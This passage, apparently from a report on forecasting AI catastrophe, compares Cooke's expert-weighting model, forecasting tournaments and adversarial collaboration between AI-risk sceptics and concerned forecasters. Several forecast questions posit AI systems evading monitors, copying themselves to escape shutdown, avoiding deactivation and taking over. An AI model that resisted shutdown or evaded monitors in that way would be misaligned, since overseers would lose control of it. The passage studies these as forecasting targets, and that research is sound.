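Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Imagine a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, and each expert's weight is proportional to how probable their forecast made the observed results. They have equal weights, so together they say 50%. Remove one of the tails, and the first expert now looks better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combination gives heads

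0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

and so gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse for every head. The weights look foolish on each toss, although the original combination was exactly right. The reply is convincing about this particular test, and removing a fifth of the seeds reduces the problem, but some of it may remain.

The classical model has also been tested less against good discussion than against equal weights. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tried both methods while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. In SHELF, experts discuss their individual estimates and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe. SHELF outperformed both the classical model and equal weights, but the study used only one group of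 experts.

### How stable are the weights?

Ten seed questions are a small sample for judging an expert. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke answered Bolger and Rowe's wider critique of the method in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), pointing to extensive public data on experts' performance.

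Those data do show that experts differ. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts made up of different people's answers. If real experts differed only through luck, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. An expert who does well on one seed therefore tends to do well on others from the same study.

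Ten or fifteen seed questions may be too few to identify the best expert. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 questions, one group at a time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their cross-validation supports the method, but not any specific set of weights.

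The extremes on a panel about AI catastrophe are Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's effectively zero. Few people would accept the result if using three different seed questions could shift all the weight from one to the other.

### When one surprise counts several times

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, which often isn't true. In one study of political violence, experts estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. A worldwide surge would push many of the true values into everybody's top interval. That one surge could then count as up to eight separate misses against an expert who had judged the uncertainty correctly.

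In October 2026 Calleo proposed a correction. It estimates how strongly the seeds move together and expresses this as a "design effect", which is 1 for independent seeds and higher for seeds with a common cause. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number of seeds. In its simplest version, the correction puts this smaller number into the usual formula:

2 × (*N* / design effect) × *I*.

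With a design effect of 2, the ten seeds in the earlier example count as five. A's calibration score rises from 0.83 to 0.93, C's from 0.31 to 0.62 and B's from 0.000005 to 0.0035. The calibration scores stay in the same order, but the weights change to 42% for A, 58% for C and 0.5% for B. C now outweighs A because there is less evidence against C's calibration, so C's narrower ranges matter more.

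The existing software lets organisers reduce the effective number of seeds through a setting called "calibration power", but it gives no principle for choosing the value. Calleo shows that the setting is equivalent to this simple correction, so organisers can now estimate the value.

In Calleo's simulations, the ordinary score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at the 5% level, instead of 5%. Adding seeds that share the same cause makes this error worse. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds carries more information than about 15 independent ones. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

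The correction can't fully separate bad luck from shared bias, since there is only one set of true values. If all the true values turn out higher than the experts expected, something unusual may have happened, or the experts may all tend to guess too low. In the political violence study, the best expert's ordinary score was below 0.001, while the corrected score ranged from 0.011 to 0.100, depending on how Calleo modelled the links between seeds. The simulated forecasts were about the same with the correction or slightly worse. But the correction does make the scores mean what they are supposed to mean, which is useful if organisers want to tell an expert that they failed.

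### What could serve as seeds for AI catastrophe?

A good seed would resolve within a year or two, have an undisputed answer, and require knowledge relevant to the danger. These are some plausible candidates:

| Candidate seed | What it would test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a named AI benchmark on a fixed date | Expectations about AI progress | Benchmark scores tend to rise together |
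| Next year's cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | Judgement about the scale of misuse | Nobody knows how much of the loss AI causes |
| Damage from the year's costliest cyberattack | Whether experts leave enough room for extremes | Only one value a year, and often a disputed one |
| Share of novices who complete a laboratory task with an AI's help | How much AI helps people without training | Trials are expensive and therefore few |
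| How often a new model evades a monitor in a specified test | Judgement about loss of control | The result depends on the test's design |

Jackson and colleagues point out that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be harder to know what attackers could have done without it, so measuring AI's contribution may require trials with novices. They also warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on.

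Benchmark scores are the easiest seeds to find, and forecasters already have a record on them. In an early forecasting contest on MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams), AI scores turned out far higher than forecasters had thought likely, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right or fairly close on four benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. An expert's score could therefore depend a lot on the year of the test.

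Even a benchmark result may not be final. After Epoch AI published its comparison, it had to revise the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%. That revision would have turned a forecast with a 95% quantile of 70% from a hit into a miss.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

The XPT tests the accuracy of people who also gave probabilities of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two trivial rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends will continue.

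The AI questions were less even. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
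| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. This may be only weak evidence that the experts' 3% for extinction from AI deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. If one expert and one superforecaster had given the two groups' probabilities for the four outcomes, and the outcomes were independent, the results would favour the expert's forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised the results on all four. If that was a single surprise, the evidence is closer to 2 or 4 to 1.

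Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. An organiser who chose only AI seeds would therefore give more weight to the experts, and one who added many seeds about other technologies would give more to the superforecasters. AI seeds are more relevant, but they mostly reward people who expect fast progress, and such people may see more danger for that reason alone.

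### A forecast that resolved early

LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November 2026.

At first sight the experts did reasonably well, since they thought this more likely than not. Their timing looks worse. If a 60% chance over 15 years is spread evenly, as a constant hazard, the chance in any one year is

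1 − 0.40^(1/15) ≈ 5.9%.

If LEAP had asked for a date in the classical format, an expert with this view would have put the 5% quantile only about ten months after the forecast. The proof came close to the early end of that expert's range. But one question isn't enough to fairly call this a failure, and probably few experts had a constant hazard in mind.

Using such a question as a seed would also be unfair to cautious forecasters. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve as "no" until 2040. Scoring only resolved questions therefore counts the early "yes" results and omits the questions still open, which makes people who expect rapid change look more accurate than they are. Organisers can avoid this by using only seeds that resolve on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score on December 31, and scoring them all on that date.

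### Does the skill carry over to a catastrophe?

The standard questions can't even record most people's views on extinction. Suppose an organiser asks how many deaths AI will cause by 2100. One expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 4%, and they agree about everything else. Both could give the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, because extinction lies above the 95% quantile for both of them. Asking for a 98% quantile as well would reveal the difference, because only the second expert would put it at extinction. But the true value should exceed a well-calibrated expert's 98% quantile in only about one question in fifty, so ten or twenty seed questions would test that quantile very weakly.

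Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, provide a closer precedent. In 2018 they used the classical model to forecast food prices after Britain left the European Union, an event without a modern parallel, with past changes in food prices as seeds. The panel's median forecast for leaving without a deal was a rise of 22.5%, with a 90% range from 1% to 52%. Someone who understands how food prices react to bad harvests and exchange rates probably knows something useful about how they would react to a new kind of trade shock. It is much less clear what familiar quantity could supply the seeds for forecasts of human extinction.

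Recruiting was also difficult. Barons and Aspinall sent out three rounds of invitations, the last to 81 people, and still found only six outside experts who could spare three days. Two of them withdrew, and the organisers filled the gaps with academic colleagues. A panel on AI catastrophe would need people who know both AI and a field such as virology or power grids. Jackson and colleagues report that such people are even rarer than ordinary specialists.

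The XPT provides the only direct evidence here on whether short-term accuracy is related to views on extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. With 38 resolved questions, many not about AI, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. But if there is none, giving nearly all the weight to the one or two best scorers would be little better than picking a participant at random.

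### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. They consider three ways to justify such a probability. Two of them, counting similar past events and calculating from a well-tested theory, aren't available for AI extinction. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster's good record can give others reason to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a record that shows skill at forecasting rare events.

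Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of many independent disasters, and the true chance is practically zero. If the true chance were 3%, the probability of seeing no disasters in *n* questions would be 0.97^*n*, which falls below 5% only after 99 questions. For a forecaster who says 0.38%, as the median superforecaster did for extinction from AI, it takes almost 800. Before reaching those totals, both forecasters can reasonably claim that nothing has happened to prove them wrong.

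They also argue on political grounds that policies restricting what people may build or publish burden those who disagree, and that a government owes those people a better reason than someone's guess. They prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

The natural reply is Grace and Karger's point that decisions imply probabilities anyway, including a decision to do nothing. The objection also doesn't favour sceptics, because it makes an estimate of 0.001% as hard to justify as one of 5%.

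Many decisions don't need a precise figure. The programme in the earlier example, which cost $100 million and halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss, was worthwhile at any risk above 0.02%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both well above that threshold, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. It would matter a great deal for a policy that costs a thousand times as much, such as a long halt to AI development, because the threshold would then be 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against using these probabilities to justify or rule out very expensive policies than against using them to justify cheap precautions.

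Cooke's model could still help with part of the estimate. An estimate might multiply an 80% chance that AI reaches a certain capability by 2030, a 50% chance that criminals get hold of it and a 25% chance that an attack then kills most of humanity despite every defence, giving a total of 10%. Organisers could find seed questions for the first two steps, score the experts on them and weight their answers. If the weighting lowered those two probabilities to 60% and 30%, the total would fall to 4.5%. But the 25% for the last step would still be an untested opinion, and if it should be 0.25%, the total would be a hundred times too high.

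## Adversarial collaboration: having opponents design the test together

Cooke's model can't show whose opinion about the last step to a catastrophe deserves more weight. But two experts who disagree about that step can still work out together what evidence would change their minds. That is the aim of adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opponents jointly designing a decisive test.

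Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published a set of rules for the method in 2001, after trying it on a dispute of their own. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that many people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error disappears when the question asks how many out of 100 such women fit each description. Kahneman disagreed, and Mellers served as the neutral arbiter. In outline, the rules are:

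1. The opponents agree on the question and on a study that could tell their views apart.
2. Before seeing any data, each says which results would change their mind. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can remember it differently later.
3. Each side may propose a further study, since the first will probably be inconclusive.
4. The arbiter controls the data and settles quarrels about procedure.
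5. Everyone signs one report. Anyone who still disagrees about what the results mean adds a comment of an agreed length.

Adversarial collaboration takes much more effort than writing a hostile reply. Clark (2022) argues that scholars need it because their prior beliefs and politics affect how they judge research, and because many adjust their methods until they get the conclusion they prefer.

### Four months of arguing for money

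The XPT was a forerunner of this approach for AI risk, though its organisers chose the questions themselves. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts in four stages. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's forecasts and reasons.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers rewarded other things. *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023) lists three, including arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses of what other people would guess. The last of these uses reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends for questions that nobody can score objectively.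 A participant predicts another group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction comes. If the group is careful and the participant can't consult it, the best approach is often to work through the evidence as its members would.

A participant can also score well by knowing how other forecasters tend to answer, without being good at foreseeing a catastrophe. As with LEAP's question about the panel's votes, the best prediction may differ from the participant's own belief, which the XPT's organisers asked for separately.

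The AI experts' median forecasts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and were offered money for persuading others, but the gap barely narrowed.

Knowledge of AI may not be the main reason for the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Among the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowing more about neural networks is unlikely to make someone more afraid of nuclear war, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile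 civilisation is in general.

Alexander suspected a simpler explanation. He wrote that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was probably too little time to absorb them.

### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Alexander's explanation in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the team recruited two groups. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

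The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

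| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |

The concerned group seems to have moved towards the sceptics, but participants mostly gave reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously that spring. Another went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without wiping people out straight away. One had found less bleak evidence about how often the arrival of modern humans drove other human species extinct, and the last gave no reason. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved.

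### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. To rank the best of them, the organisers needed to measure how much an answer to each would change somebody's belief.

Suppose Maya puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 25% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to escape being shut down. If it does, she will say 50%, and if it doesn't, 10%. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Her expected change in belief is

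0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 percentage points.

Now take a more dramatic event, such as an AI system seizing a nuclear arsenal by 2030. Maya gives this a 1% chance, and it would raise her estimate to 90%. Without it she would be at about 19.3%, so her expected change is only

0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 1.4 points.

The arsenal is the more frightening prospect but a much worse crux, because it very likely won't exist by 2030, and Maya will learn almost nothing from its absence.

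Percentage points are a poor unit for sceptics, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but hardly registers. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use relative entropy, the measure behind Cooke's calibration score. If *p* is the present belief and *q* the belief after an answer, the answer is worth

*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The crux's "value of information" is the average of its two answers' values, weighted by their probabilities. For Maya's self-copying question, this is 0.25 × 0.223 + 0.75 × 0.037, or about 0.083. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500 to her, so the question provides about 17% of that value. The question about the arsenal provides about 2%.

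None of the real questions resolving by 2030 came close to 17% for the median member of either group. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates, which had 2.4% of an oracle's value. The sceptics' best question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, and the alignment researchers changing theirs wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people they trust would only change their minds for a good reason. That assumption is sensible, but these questions are disappointing cruxes because they don't show what that reason would be.

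Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% and whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are released. Both questions come up often in the public debate about AI.

### The best crux

The organisers also scored how far each question would bring two opponents together. The winner was whether METR, the group that evaluates AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Counting two versions of the question, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

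| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds for a "yes" gives a combined chance of about 22%. The gap they can expect after the answer is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

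about one point less than now. A "yes" would drive them further apart, and they converge only if the answer is "no" and Yael relaxes a little.

Even that one point depends on whose forecast of the answer they use. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect their own belief to go up or down on average, and Blake's hardly moves either way. The expected gap shrinks only under Blake's forecast, because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does and so expects Yael to become less worried.

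### Which premises they share

Although the cruxes were weak, the organisers asked about many of the beliefs behind each group's estimate, which gave the project information that ESPAI can't produce. A survey would have recorded only the estimates, 20% for one group and 0.12% for the other.

| Question (group medians) | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
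| Such AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

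The sceptics accept that very capable AI is coming this century, but they doubt that it will be widely used so soon, that it will acquire goals that require killing people, and that killing everyone is feasible. Arguments about why AI would turn against people are therefore more likely to persuade them than arguments about how fast it is improving. The row on economic growth is less useful than it looks, because participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference.

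The organisers also asked about a broader set of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The 40% and 30% forecasts mentioned earlier are for these harms over a thousand years, and the breakdown by period shows why the groups' forecasts were close.

| At least one of the broader harms | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
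| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Counting a broader range of harms while keeping the deadline at 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5, but leaves them 27 percentage points apart. Extending the deadline closes most of the remaining gap, because the sceptics expect much of the danger after 2100. The sceptics' estimates for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because they are medians, which need not add up to the median total. Neither pair of totals shows that the groups agree about the present century.

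These forecasts reflect a disagreement about whether extinction or survival needs explaining. The sceptics tended to argue that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while the concerned group tended to argue that survival requires many things to go right. Suppose four independent dangers each have a 30% chance of materialising. If extinction requires all four, its probability is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If any one of them is enough, it is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. Two people who agree on the probability of each danger could therefore give probabilities of extinction that differ almost a hundredfold.

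Many of the sceptics still found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Stubbornness, worldview or weak evidence?

A theorem by Robert Aumann makes the lack of movement look strange. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's present beliefs and rationality. The weak point is the assumption of shared priors. To move from 0.1% to 20%, someone needs evidence about 250 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Evidence ten times as likely would move the sceptic from 0.1% to only 1%, and would move someone at 25% to 77%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, and they would be further apart than before.

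The participants didn't get evidence of that strength. In Kahneman and Hertwig's version of the method, the opponents run an experiment, while these 22 people read, talked and forecast. The test these 22 designed is due to produce a result by 2030, so their failure to agree in 2023 is weak evidence about whether the method works. Researchers who do run experiments together often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

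One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough, especially since its supporters would like to think they are saving the world. This has some force, but the sceptics' arguments didn't do much better with the concerned group, several of whom also had strong forecasting records. Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on complicated arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened.

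Rosenberg and colleagues are more confident about ruling out misunderstanding. After the project, each side summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries largely matched what the other side had written. They call this and the long engagement "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in the report's summary, but "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A stricter test would mix genuine summaries with the sceptics' imitations and see whether the concerned participants could tell them apart.

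### What the method leaves unrepaired

Adversarial collaboration does not fix sampling problems. The organisers recruited people who put the risk below 1% and people they expected to put it above 10%, which guaranteed a gap and left out anyone at 5%, like the median respondent in ESPAI. The group medians of 20% and 0.12% therefore don't show how common either view is. Pooling the groups would be worse, because the result would depend on how many people were recruited from each side. Every sceptic finished at 2% or lower and every concerned participant at 2.4% or higher, so the median of all 22 is 2.2%, halfway between the highest sceptic and the lowest concerned participant. Recruiting five more sceptics would have moved the median into the sceptics' range without anyone changing their mind.

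Adversarial collaboration only partly fixes vague definitions. One sceptic doubled an estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died later. Few surveys would have caught that misreading. But readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found other gaps. One asked whether AI would be the "primary force" in the world if people deferred to AI advisers that truly served their interests. Another asked what counts as avoiding deactivation in the METR question. It might be enough for an AI system to rent computers from several companies and restart itself when one copy is shut down, or the system might have to break into secure private data centres, which is much harder. If the judges can't agree on this in 2030, they won't be able to resolve the project's best crux.

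The choice of judges could cause trouble too. A panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy or a similar group would decide which evaluators count as similar to METR, and experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether anyone has solved the alignment problem. Kahneman's rules call for an arbiter whom both sides trust. The 22 participants suggested revisions to the report but didn't sign it, whereas Kahneman and Hertwig signed theirs.

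Conditional forecasts are also fragile. The organisers asked what the risk would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second about ten times as large as the first. With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said 37%, well above the group's usual estimate. With an hour, the median was 17%, below the usual estimate. Perhaps on reflection they expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting, but a crux can't be very reliable if whether it raises or lowers the forecast depends on how long people think.

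Opponents may also agree on a test because no result would undermine either side's position. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, describes how searching for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of points peripheral to the theories.

Survey organisers could still borrow the crux without the eight weeks of calls. They could ask each respondent for the chance that METR finds the dangerous abilities by 2030, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the risk if it doesn't. Someone who answers 10%, 30% and 4% has implied an overall risk of

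0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%,

so if the same person has also written 5%, the organisers can point out the mismatch and ask which number to change.
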